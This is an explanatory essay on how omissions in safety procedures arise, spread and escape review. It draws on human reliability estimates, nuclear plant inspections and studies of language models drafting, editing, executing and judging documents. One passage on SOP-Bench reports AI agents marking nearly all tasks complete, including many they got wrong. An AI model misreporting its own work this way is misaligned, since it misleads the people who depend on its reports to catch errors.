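Let *a* be the chance that a draft has a particular gap and *r* the chance that review misses it. Workers use the approved procedure *N* times, and each use with the gap has a chance *q* of causing harm. Then

expected harms = *a* × *r* × *N* × *q*

Here *a* × *r* is the chance that the approved procedure has the gap, and *N* × *q* is the number of harms to expect if it does.

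Suppose 10% of drafts for presses like the one in the metalworking shop omit the step for bleeding the accumulator, and reviewers miss half of these omissions. Then 5% of approved procedures lack the step. If fitters use each procedure 200 times, and each use without the step has a 1% chance of injuring someone, the expected number of injuries per shop is 0.05 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.1.

Now suppose every procedure is correct, but fitters forget the step in 5% of jobs, independently of one another. The expected number of injuries is still 0.1, but the chance that anyone gets hurt is different:

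shared error: 0.05 × (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>) = 4.3%

separate slips: 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.01)<sup>200</sup> = 9.5%

| Outcome over 200 uses | Shared error | Separate slips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one injury | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Chance of three or more injuries | 1.6% | 0.015% |
| Average number of injuries where there is at least one | 2.3 | 1.05 |

In either case, 100 such shops would have about ten injuries between them. With the shared error, 95 shops have a sound procedure and no injuries from this cause, while the other five average two injuries each. With separate slips, nine or ten shops have an injury, and hardly any have a second. A shop is about 100 times as likely to have three or more injuries with the shared error as with separate slips.

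A shop can't easily tell from its own record whether it is one of the five. After 50 uses without an injury, the chance that its procedure has the gap falls only from 5% to about 3%, because even a faulty procedure would produce no injuries in 50 uses about 60% of the time.

Even that may be too reassuring, because *q* varies between workers. Suppose experienced fitters who always bleed the accumulator do 190 of the 200 jobs, and contractors who face a 20% risk do the other ten. The average risk is still 1%, and the shop should expect two injuries. But the 190 safe jobs provide no evidence about whether the procedure is right.

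### One correction repairs every later use

A defender of shared procedures can reply that a shared error is easier to fix than individual lapses. Adding the missing bleed step to the document corrects it for every later reader, but no edit will stop 20 fitters from occasionally forgetting a step that is already there.

This reply holds in the model if people learn quickly. If the first injury always leads to a correction, the expected number of injuries in a shop with the gap is 0.87 instead of 2. The average across all shops falls from 0.1 to 0.043, less than half the figure for separate slips.

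But an investigator may blame the fitter or not suspect the procedure. If only one injury in five leads to the right correction, the expected number of injuries in a shop with the gap is still about 1.65. Reporting the gap before anyone is hurt reduces injuries much more. If each use has a 2% chance of producing a report that gets the document fixed, and injuries lead to no corrections, the expected number falls from 2 to about 0.5.

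### Estimates from a nuclear handbook

The best-known source of numbers for human errors like these is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set it out for engineers who had to estimate how often mistakes would disable a plant's safety systems. The final edition followed in 1983. These are estimates from the 1980 draft, with the uncertainty range it gives for each:

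| Error | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Writer omits an item from a written procedure | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |
| Checker misses an error in a list of valves or set of tags | 10% | 5–50% |
| Worker skips an item in a long procedure that has no boxes to tick | 1% | 0.5–5% |
| Worker skips an item in a long procedure and ticks the boxes properly | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |
| Maintenance worker doesn't use the procedure provided | 30% | 5–90% |

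By these estimates, a given step has a 0.3% × 10% = 0.03% chance of being missing from an approved procedure. A worker would skip it about 1% of the time even when it was there. Workers' separate slips would therefore be over 30 times as common as the shared error, and better tick boxes would prevent more missed steps than better review. The document becomes the larger source of missed steps once more than about 1% of approved procedures lack the step, as 5% did in the invented example.

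The 0.3% for writers isn't comparable to the higher failure rates of language models, because it covers only a writer who knows that an item belongs in the document and leaves it out by accident. Swain and Guttmann exclude the error of providing "incomplete or misleading information". A coordinator who has never heard of the accumulator will omit the bleed step almost every time, and so will a model working from that coordinator's request. Even at 0.3% per item, a procedure with 30 items has about a 9% chance of lacking at least one before review.

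The 10% for checkers is also much lower than the roughly two thirds of errors that doctors missed in AI-drafted messages, but the tasks are very different, since checking a list of valves is a narrow job with a definite right answer. The handbook also says engineers should allow no credit for a check on valve work if the checker looks only at the paperwork. A supervisor who reads a signed form doesn't learn whether the valve is open. The same reasoning seems to apply to an approver who reads the press procedure at a desk, so that approver's *r* for the missing bleed step may be close to 100%.

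These numbers are over 45 years old. They are based partly on expert opinion and partly on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, the military and experiments with artificial tasks. Swain and Guttmann considered them good enough to compare designs and procedures within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants".

One test of a related method was fairly encouraging. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a comparison of estimates from ASEP, a shortened relative of THERP, with operators' results in their requalification exams. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, and the estimates differed from the actual failure rate by a factor of two on average. That is decent accuracy for such rare errors, but the exams tested people operating a plant, and examiners had to fill gaps in the records with their own judgement. The result doesn't show that the estimates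 for writers and checkers are equally good, and nobody in 1980 was reviewing fluent drafts from a machine.

### Three signatures and three checks

An organisation can try to catch more gaps by asking more people to sign off on a procedure. If three reviewers work independently and each misses 10% of gaps, all three miss a given gap only 0.1% of the time. This calculation fails if the second reviewer relaxes after seeing the first one's signature, or if all three lack the same piece of knowledge.

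THERP calls this dependence and divides it into five levels. If a reviewer working alone has a chance *P* of missing a gap, THERP's equations give the higher chance that a reviewer misses it after the previous one has. The table applies the equations to three reviewers in a row, first with *P* at the handbook's 10% and then at the two thirds from the doctors.

| Dependence | Chance that the next reviewer also misses it | All three miss it, *P* = 10% | All three miss it, *P* = 67% |
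|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 0.1% | 30% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*) ÷ 20 | 0.2% | 31% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*) ÷ 7 | 0.5% | 34% |
| High | (1 + *P*) ÷ 2 | 3% | 46% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 67% |

With high dependence and good reviewers, the second and third signatures still cut the miss rate from 10% to 3%, but that is 30 times the rate for independent reviewers. If the reviewers are as poor as the doctors were, three of them would miss 30% of the gaps even if they were completely independent, and one reviewer who misses only 10% would do better than all three.

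Adding reviewers can also let more gaps through. If each of three reviewers takes less care because two others will sign, and so misses 30% of gaps instead of 10%, about 13% of gaps will get past all three when the reviewers are highly dependent. One careful reviewer working alone would miss 10%.

A 1983 NRC guide to using the handbook says there are no cut-and-dried rules for choosing the level of dependence and that the choice depends heavily on the situation. In its worked example, two senior operators deal with a coolant leak while one of them is on the telephone directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. The guide assumes high dependence, because the operator on the telephone will mostly trust the other to get things right and will catch about half of the mistakes. An approver who signs below two colleagues' names while busy with something else seems to be in a similar position,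 but nobody appears to have measured this.

Reviewers who never talk to each other can still be dependent, because some gaps are hard for everyone to spot. The three pharmacists who separately checked GPT-4's rewritten medicine pages may be an example. Together they found omissions in 30 subsections. If their detections had been statistically independent, their average detection rate implies that about 11 of those subsections would have been flagged by one pharmacist, 13 by two and 5 by all three. The actual numbers were 14, 8 and 8, so more subsections were flagged by just one pharmacist or by all three than chance would predict. This is only a hint, since the numbers are small and some of the lone flags may have been too strict. The press is a clearer case, because if none of three approvers has seen the accumulator, their reviews of the bleed step are completely dependent, however carefully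 each of them reads.

Hospitals have tried to deal with this problem when double-checking medicines. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, distinguishes independent checks, in which two people verify the information separately, from primed checks, in which the first person shares details that can bias the second. It cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce medication errors more than single checks. A second check may still help, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a second signature halves its errors.

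### Copies that the correction doesn't reach

An error may have to be corrected in several documents, because people copy from a procedure after it is approved. A supervisor at another site uses it as a template for a similar press, a trainer turns it into slides, and someone translates it for workers who read Spanish more easily than English. Someone else laminates the main steps and hangs them on the machine.

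Each copy adds uses to *N*, and document control may not cover every copy. When the shop adds the bleed step, it withdraws the old version of the procedure, but the slides, the translation and the laminated card may stay as they were. If half of the later jobs rely on uncorrected copies, the correction reaches only the other half. There seems to be no study of how often this happens. Language models probably make it more common because they make slides and translations so easy to produce.

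Merging documents also concentrates the risk. The safety specialist at the Cargill plant had AI merge 50 nearly identical job procedures into one. If each of the 50 had a 5% chance of a given gap, at least one would have it over 90% of the time, but each gap would affect only a fiftieth of the work. The merged document has a 5% chance of a gap that affects all of it. The expected harm is the same, and merging could well reduce it, because the plant can spend on one document the time it would have needed to review 50. That gain disappears if the plant reviews the merged document no more carefully than it would have reviewed each of the old ones. The 90% figure also assumes that the gaps were independent, which they may not have been, since nearly identical procedures have usually been copied from one another.

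A similar pattern could appear across an industry if many firms use the same model. Suppose 100 firms each have a 5% chance of approving a procedure with a particular gap. If their errors are independent, about five firms will have it. If the errors come entirely from a weakness in the shared model, there is a 95% chance that no firm has the gap and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The real situation is presumably in between, because firms supply different facts and have different reviewers.

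There is no direct evidence on how far models repeat the same gap for different firms. One reason to expect some repetition is that a model without site information falls back on what it learned in training. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write two accident scenarios for a nuclear plant without plant data, then analyse where operators might go wrong. The scenarios were technically coherent, but two of the pressure settings may not belong to the same plant design. Two experts found that the analysis skipped steps the method requires, including the task analysis, and borrowed terms from other methods. This example covers only one model and one problem, but many firms asking for a generic procedure could plausibly receive the same mixture of details from other plants.

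Shared templates, consultants and manufacturers' manuals spread the same error to many firms long before language models did. But a manufacturer usually knows who bought its machine and can send them a correction. The developer of a model can improve later drafts, but it has no list of the procedures that firms have already approved. A firm that finds a gap in its procedure could warn the others only if it recorded which model wrote the draft and had somewhere to report the gap.

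### What repeated editing does to a document

The chance of a gap grows after the first draft because each revision can drop something. If each revision has a 1% chance of dropping the bleed step and nobody ever puts it back, the step has an 18% chance of being gone after 20 revisions. People lose steps this way too, as Esso did before the Longford explosion.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the best evidence on models. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to crystallography files. It uses pairs of instructions that cancel out, so an expert doesn't have to check every edit. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end with the original ledger, so any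 difference is damage. Software written for each kind of document compares the two versions. For a recipe, it checks the ingredients, quantities, steps and tips, and ignores harmless changes such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. At the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals, Claude Opus 4.6's 73.1% and GPT-5.4's 71.5%. The 19 models averaged about 50%. After two edits, the three best models had scored between 94% and 97%, so a brief trial would have made them look fairly safe.

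About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips in which the score fell by 10 points or more. By the end, this had happened at least once in 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A document might therefore come through several revisions almost undamaged and then lose a lot in the next one, so a model's good record is a poor reason to stop checking its edits.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. This suggests that we should expect wrong values and changed steps in a procedure as much as missing steps. But Laban and colleagues counted content as deleted only if the number of elements fell. If a model dropped the bleed step and added a needless one, the number would stay the same and they would count the loss as an alteration.

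Several conditions made the damage worse:

- **Length.** After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.
- **Irrelevant attachments.** GPT-5.4's final score was 71.5% when the prompt included related documents that it didn't need, and 77.8% when it didn't.
- **Reorganising.** Splitting, merging and sorting into categories were harder than small local changes.

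Someone who wants to change one torque value would do better to give the model only the relevant section than the whole manual and its appendices. Merging 50 job procedures is among the riskier requests.

In a basic set-up, all four models that Laban and colleagues tested did slightly worse when they had tools for searching, replacing and running code. Such tools ought to help, because they let a model change one line without rewriting the rest, but the models still wrote out most files themselves, which partly explains the result. A better-designed editing system might do well.

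The benchmark is harsher than most revision of procedures. Its edits are large, nobody checks the document between them, and a company that revises a procedure once a year would take 20 years to make 20 edits. But someone polishing a draft with a chatbot can make 20 requests in an afternoon and send only the last version to the approver. Newer models probably lose less. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were 16 months apart.

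Revision can raise *r* as well as *a*. An approver who reads the note "updated the torque value in step 12" will naturally look at step 12. If the model also dropped step 7, the approver won't learn of it from the note. But the approver can compare the revision with the previous version, which nobody could do for the first draft.

### When software follows the procedure

Some organisations now give their procedures to AI agents instead of people. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works at Amazon. Experts wrote procedures for 12 kinds of business work, such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft, and a model helped refine them. In each of the benchmark's 2,411 tasks, an agent receives the procedure, the details of a case and software tools that return prepared answers, and it has to reach the right final result.

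Results varied widely between procedures. The best combination of model and agent design got every patient registration right, but the best one for checking business customers got only 58% right. In some cases, the agent's design mattered as much as the model. On aircraft inspection, Claude Opus 4 was right 45% of the time in a simple design that only calls tools, and 97% of the time in one that writes out its reasoning between actions. Newer models weren't always better. In the reasoning design, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.3%. Models released since may well do better, but a company would have to test that on its own procedures.

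The most worrying result for the spread of errors is that the agents rarely stopped, whereas a confused fitter may stop and ask someone. In the simple design, Claude Opus 4 marked all 150 aircraft inspections as complete, including the 55% it got wrong. Across all the procedures, it marked nearly every task as complete in both designs but got only about 70% right.

Agents may also be worse at filling gaps that people fill without thinking. Nandi and colleagues cite a real patient registration procedure that requires staff to verify insurance in two separate steps but never explains how. Experienced staff can probably work out what it means, but it confused the models. That makes *q* higher for an agent than for an experienced worker with the same document. *N* can also rise much faster. An agent could process 200 cases in a morning, all of them before the first complaint leads to a correction.

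These were office tasks with simulated tools, and nobody removed a necessary step to see whether the agents would notice. That experiment would be easy to add and would test more directly how a faulty procedure spreads. Agents also have an advantage over people once somebody finds a gap. If the company keeps logs, it can identify and redo every case the agent handled under the faulty version. The agent then uses the corrected version from the next case onward, without retraining. The metalworking shop would struggle to find out which fitters had learned the old press procedure or still had a copy in their toolbox.

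## Can a second language model find what is missing?

Checking a draft with a second language model (an LLM judge) costs less than a dollar, so a firm could easily add it to the approver's review. In the most relevant test, on clinical notes, ordinary judges were good at catching added or altered statements but little better than chance at catching omissions. Judges did better on omissions when a model first listed the facts a note should contain and then looked for each one, but they still missed most of the notes with an omission. Nobody seems to have run such a test on workplace procedures, which have no complete source from which to draw up the list.

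### Finding deleted lines with the original alongside

Finding missing text is easiest when the model also has the complete version. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code. The F1 score they used falls when a model overlooks missing lines and also when it names lines that aren't missing.

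The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems but only 31% on code, where no model scored above 40%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may have trouble noticing when a procedure lacks a single step.

Three of the models were much better at finding added text than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the documents, all three scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. When lines were missing, they averaged 46% on poems and 32% on code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in code much more than a wrong valve number would in a procedure.

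Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model finds the relevant parts of a text while it generates an answer. Attention matches against text that is present, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. They tested this by putting the words "missing line" at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83%. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since markers at the gaps would help any reader. Using this method on a real draft would require already knowing where the gaps are.

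These scores are now mostly out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with a model labelled Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 23% with one reconstruction of the test and 45% with another, so some of the difficulty may come from how researchers set up the test. Fu and colleagues had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can notice subtler omissions, such as missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

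They also point out that a simple program could solve all their tasks, so an ordinary file comparison is enough to check a small revision. A second model is more useful when the first has reworded the whole document or when there is no earlier version.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes tested this harder task. The judge received the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and had to decide whether the note was sound. The consultations were simulated or invented.

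The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error, and used 495 of the pairs in the main evaluation. In 293 of these, the copy was missing a fact, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered one. Models had to repair the doctors' own notes before they could serve as the clean versions, because an AI audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

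Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, made up of every combination of three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers

They measured how well each design could tell the two notes in a pair apart:

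paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that guesses or gives every note the same score gets 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best design gave the flawed note a lower score in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, which comes to about 0.63 when ties count as half.

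Even that figure overstates how well a judge would do in practice, because an approver never has a perfect copy of the draft to compare it with. The more relevant measures are how often a judge flags a flawed note shown on its own and how often it flags a clean one. One yes/no design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the clean notes.

In a smaller study, *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked four small models to judge worked solutions to maths problems with a necessary step deleted. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. Madiraju had asked whether the answer followed, so a model could reasonably pass a solution if the missing step was obvious from the rest. But a manager who asks a chatbot "Is this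 procedure correct?" is asking a similarly loose question, and a fitter can't always work out the missing step.

### Why rewording and voting barely helped

Each of the three choices in the judge designs made a small difference. Telling the judge to look for omissions and asking for a score instead of a yes or no each raised paired discrimination by 0.05 on average. Asking eight times added less than 0.04. None of these changes produced a judge that reliably flagged flawed notes without also flagging many clean ones.

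Stricter instructions mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judge having no particular text to examine when it is asked "Is anything missing?"

Taking a vote among a judge model's answers can cancel out random errors, but it can't supply a fact that the model overlooks every time. Eight answers from one model are likely to be highly correlated, as several approvers' signatures can be.

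The instructions for the firm's own commercial judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge flagged from 13% to 26%, but it flagged 12% of clean notes under all three wordings. Fox and colleagues also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, but the apparent gains disappeared on new notes.

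### Listing the facts, then checking each one

What helped was turning one open question into many closed ones. The researchers' main method, which they call a pipeline, works like this:

1. One model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
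3. The judge decides, fact by fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other method uses a single prompt that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one and then give a score. The prompt-rewriting software had produced this prompt earlier, but it worked badly until the researchers allowed the model to reason. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

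| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes/no, eight votes | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Open question, score, eight votes | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

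The single prompt catches more and costs about 5 cents a run, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a number, so the approver would have to reread the whole document to find the problem. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which someone can check in a minute. But the pipeline is poor at catching false statements, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it needs another judge to catch them.

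Passing either check is only weak evidence that a document has no important gaps. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts lack something important, and the rates in the table apply. The pipeline would flag about five of those 20, along with two sound drafts. Of the 93 drafts that passed, 15 would still have a gap, so passing would lower the chance of a gap only from 20% to 16%. With the single prompt, the chance would fall to 14%.

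How the system combines the answers also affects how many flawed notes it catches. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed ones 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the total. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging notes whose average score fell below a threshold caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. A procedure could therefore score 97% for completeness and still lack the step that prevents an injury.

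Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still be mentioned in the diagnosis. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, which is about the rate at which it flags clean notes. In about 90% of the 57 notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

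The thresholds also did not carry over to 261 notes written by commercial products. The pipeline flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong, and the single prompt flagged 44%. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5% of the others. A firm using either method on its procedures would have to set the threshold with its own documents.

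Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They benefit if people believe that ordinary judges fail and a more elaborate system works. The pipeline and their method for building the test both start by listing facts from the transcript, which may give the pipeline an advantage. A physician compared ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge without knowing which was which, and agreed with the pipeline every time, but the physician was one of the researchers.

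Some of their results count against their interests, which makes the study more believable. Their commercial judge scored 0.52 on omissions, barely better than chance, and the cheap prompt caught more flawed notes than the pipeline. They also released the test and the judges' answers, so others can check the work.

### A reviewer can question only what it can name

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a perfect judge could miss an omission. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a given item belongs in a document. The reviewer can find wrong items by checking each one on the page, but has to think of a missing item before checking whether it belongs. The reviewer therefore can't prove that the document is complete without knowing how many items there should be or checking every possible candidate.

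A reviewer can still notice omissions, but the models that Chen and colleagues tested were bad at it. The researchers took lists of words that share a meaning, added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, and gave the lists to the models. Two mid-sized Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. A larger Qwen model recovered 38% of the deleted words, but it also suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already correct.

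This many suggestions would be a problem in document control. An approver who receives a dozen proposed additions to every draft will probably start skimming them, much as the operators at Longford came to treat constant alarms as a nuisance.

In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it didn't have to come up with the missing words itself. It caught 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the planted omissions. But it also suggested adding words to 54% of the lists that were missing none, so Chen and colleagues could not separate its ability to detect omissions from its tendency to suggest additions.

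### Better judges narrow the gap

In most of their tests in the clinical study, Fox and colleagues used a GPT model without reasoning as the judge. The strongest contrary result came when they gave one of the ordinary scoring prompts to a Gemini model instead. It flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones, which is close to the pipeline's result, without using a list of facts. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, because the Gemini model could not run with reasoning switched off.

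Listing the facts still helped slightly with Gemini. On a smaller set of notes, the pipeline caught 22% of those with omissions, compared with 17% for the ordinary prompt, at the same false-alarm rate. Gemini also still did worse on omissions than on added or altered content, scoring 0.68 and 0.96 respectively with the ordinary prompt.

On that smaller set, letting the GPT model reason raised an ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, about halfway to the 0.79 that a simpler version of the pipeline achieved. But reasoning barely improved results with another prompt, which the researchers had written specifically to find omissions. Stronger models now exist, so current judges may well do better than any of these figures.

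Chen and colleagues found that reasoning nearly solved the problem in one task. When GPT-5.1 had to pick out every word that fitted a simple rule, reasoning raised its F1 score from 67% to 98%, presumably because the model could then test the words one at a time. When models had to write software tests from a prose description, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a lot but did not help GPT-5.1.

Finding the hazards on a machine is more like the second task. A model can easily write a rule such as "include every vessel that holds pressure after shutdown", but somebody has to apply it to the actual machine.

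### A new procedure has no transcript

The judges of clinical notes could take their list of required items from the transcript. For a new procedure, that list has to come from several sources, mainly the manufacturer's manual, the regulations and a hazard analysis of the machine as it is now. Only the hazard analysis is likely to include anything a contractor added to the machine later.

Suppose the coordinator in the hydraulic press example makes a list from OSHA's standard and the press manual, then has a model check the draft against that list. The model finds two gaps. The coordinator adds "Release all stored energy" and "Prop the ram", and runs the check again.

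| Required item | Source | On the coordinator's list? | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the main disconnect | OSHA's standard | Yes | Present | Present |
| Release or restrain stored energy | OSHA's standard | Yes | Absent | Present |
| Prop the ram | Press manual | Yes | Absent | Present |
| Bleed the accumulator and check that its gauge reads zero | Hazard analysis at the press | No | Not checked | Not checked |

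The check has improved the draft, since the prop alone could save someone's life. But the procedure still doesn't tell the fitter to open the bleed valve, even though every item on the list is now present. A perfect judge would give the same result, because the accumulator isn't on the list. The manager who approves the procedure may also trust it more, since it comes with a report showing no missing items.

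The web versions that the How2Everything judge used had the same weakness. A list from the model that wrote the draft is risky too, because whatever led the model to omit a step from the draft may also lead it to omit that step from the list. Asking the model repeatedly may not fix this. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, ten varied attempts by the same model together found at most 55% of the correct items.

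The wording of each item also matters. If the item is just "stored energy", a judge, like an approver, may pass a procedure that only mentions it in the list of hazards. Both methods failed on clinical notes with a similar problem, but it is more dangerous in a procedure, because there may be no step telling the fitter to open the valve. A better item would be "a numbered step tells the fitter to open the bleed valve before loosening the hose", which also covers the order of the steps. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately for a similar reason, though they haven't tested it.

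Omissions may be easier to detect in procedures than in clinical notes. A good note can leave out minor facts, so the pipeline had to ignore everything except critical ones. When the researchers also counted moderately important facts, it flagged 59% of the notes with omissions but also 36% of the clean ones. A lockout procedure can legitimately omit less, so a firm could flag every item on a well-made list that the procedure leaves out, with fewer false alarms. The detection rate might then be well above 25%, but nobody has measured it.

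A model can also help to build the list if it generates questions instead of guesses. Accumulators are common in hydraulic systems, so a model could generate the question, "Does this press have an accumulator, and where is its bleed valve?" It is less likely to generate one about an unusual modification. A coordinator given fifty questions per machine would also be tempted to answer from memory instead of checking the machine.

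## Which checks would catch a dangerous gap before the procedure is used?

The surest way to find out whether a press has an accumulator is to look at the press. This is called a walkdown, and it is one of several checks that people in hazardous industries already use on procedures written by colleagues. These checks work just as well on a model's draft because they compare it with something outside the document, such as the machine, the law or a worker's attempt to follow it. A proofreader compares the draft only with itself, so can't discover that a step for bleeding the accumulator is missing.

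There is little evidence on how many gaps each check exposes, and nobody seems to have compared all the checks on the same faulty procedures. Ostrom, Hill and colleagues searched for advice on writing procedures at a test reactor in Idaho and concluded that most of it was "good practice" without experimental proof (*Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*). The rest of this section therefore relies heavily on inspection reports and reasoning.

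### What nuclear plants learned

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, investigators found many faults in the plant's procedures. In 1982 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published guidelines for preparing emergency procedures (NUREG-0899) and required each plant to describe how it would verify and validate them. According to Ostrom and colleagues, verification checks whether a procedure is technically correct according to the design documents and follows the plant's own writing rules, while validation checks whether people can use it.

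A validation plan for the Nine Mile Point plant, in the NRC's files, also checks whether a procedure fits the hardware, the operators' abilities, the other procedures and the number of people on shift. A procedure that needs three people will fail on a night shift of two, even if every step is correct.

Eight of the first ten plant operators that NRC evaluated had not adequately verified and validated their emergency procedures, according to its *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987). NRC then inspected 29 plants and reported the results in NUREG-1358 (1989). Ostrom and colleagues recount that some of those plants had skipped verification and validation altogether.

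The problems continued into the 1990s. NRC's *Information Notice 92-76* (1992) lists incomplete steps, equipment that operators couldn't reach, actions that needed instruments the plant didn't have, and missing guidance on critical actions such as bypassing interlocks. People wrote all these procedures knowing that a regulator might read them. A small machine shop that has a model's draft and no inspector is unlikely to do better without deliberate effort.

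### Tracing each requirement to a step

To trace requirements, a reviewer uses the law, the manufacturer's manual and the hazard analysis to list everything the procedure must deal with, then writes beside each item the number of the step that covers it. An item with no step number is a gap. The reviewer then looks for a source that supports each step, which exposes invented content, such as a torque value that appears in no manual.

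A simple trace from the guidelines to the procedures would have exposed a serious gap at Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant in California. In December 1985 the plant lost power to its main control system and the reactor cooled too quickly. The owners of similar reactors had jointly written generic guidelines that included a procedure for this failure, but the NRC found that Rancho Seco's own emergency procedures left it out. Someone could have found the omission without any engineering insight by checking off the guidelines one by one.

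NRC inspectors made this kind of comparison at the Cooper plant in Nebraska in 1988. The plant's version lacked a step for filling pipes that the water-level instruments depend on. The generic guidelines listed seven back-up systems for injecting boron, which stops the nuclear reaction. Cooper had adopted only one of them and had not recorded this as a difference. The inspectors noticed that this system would have no power if the plant lost its outside electricity supply. They found the difference by tracing, but they needed to know the plant's wiring to see why it mattered.

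Cooper had also worked from a draft revision of the guidelines instead of the version the NRC had approved, so even a perfect trace between the procedure and that draft could have left gaps.

Like the coordinator's list of required items, tracing exposes the hydraulic press's missing bleed step only if somebody recorded the contractor's work. Old working copies are worth searching for such facts. Cattarin reports that operators' notes at a refinery in Fredericia, Denmark, used to accumulate on printed procedures, and nobody systematically added them to the master documents. In the press shop, a pencilled "bleed first" on an old copy might be the only written evidence of the accumulator.

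### Listing the hazards before opening the draft

Reviewers who start by reading the draft tend to focus on the hazards it mentions. To avoid this, a reviewer can start with only the name of the job and the machine, and list what could hurt someone and what must be true before work begins. The reviewer then reads the draft and looks for a step that deals with each item. This takes an hour at most.

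The reviewer can't list a hazard they have never heard of. The manager who thinks of the press as an electrical machine may write only "electric shock" and "crushed hand". A printed list of energy types (electrical, hydraulic, compressed gas, springs, gravity, heat, chemical) would help, because the manager would have to write something beside "hydraulic". Even "don't know" would give the manager a question to ask a fitter.

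Nobody seems to have measured how well it works for people reviewing a procedure to list what it should contain before they read the draft. Language models caught more omissions in clinical notes when they listed the expected facts first, which is mildly encouraging. But a reviewer might abandon a good list after reading a confidently worded draft, just as some pathologists gave up correct estimates. A sensible precaution is to keep the list on file and have the reviewer give a reason for every item they cross off.

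### Walking the procedure down

In a walkdown, one person usually reads each step aloud at the equipment while another points to the control or gauge it mentions, without operating anything. They check that the control or gauge exists, that its label matches the procedure, that a worker can reach it, and that any gauge can show the value in the step.

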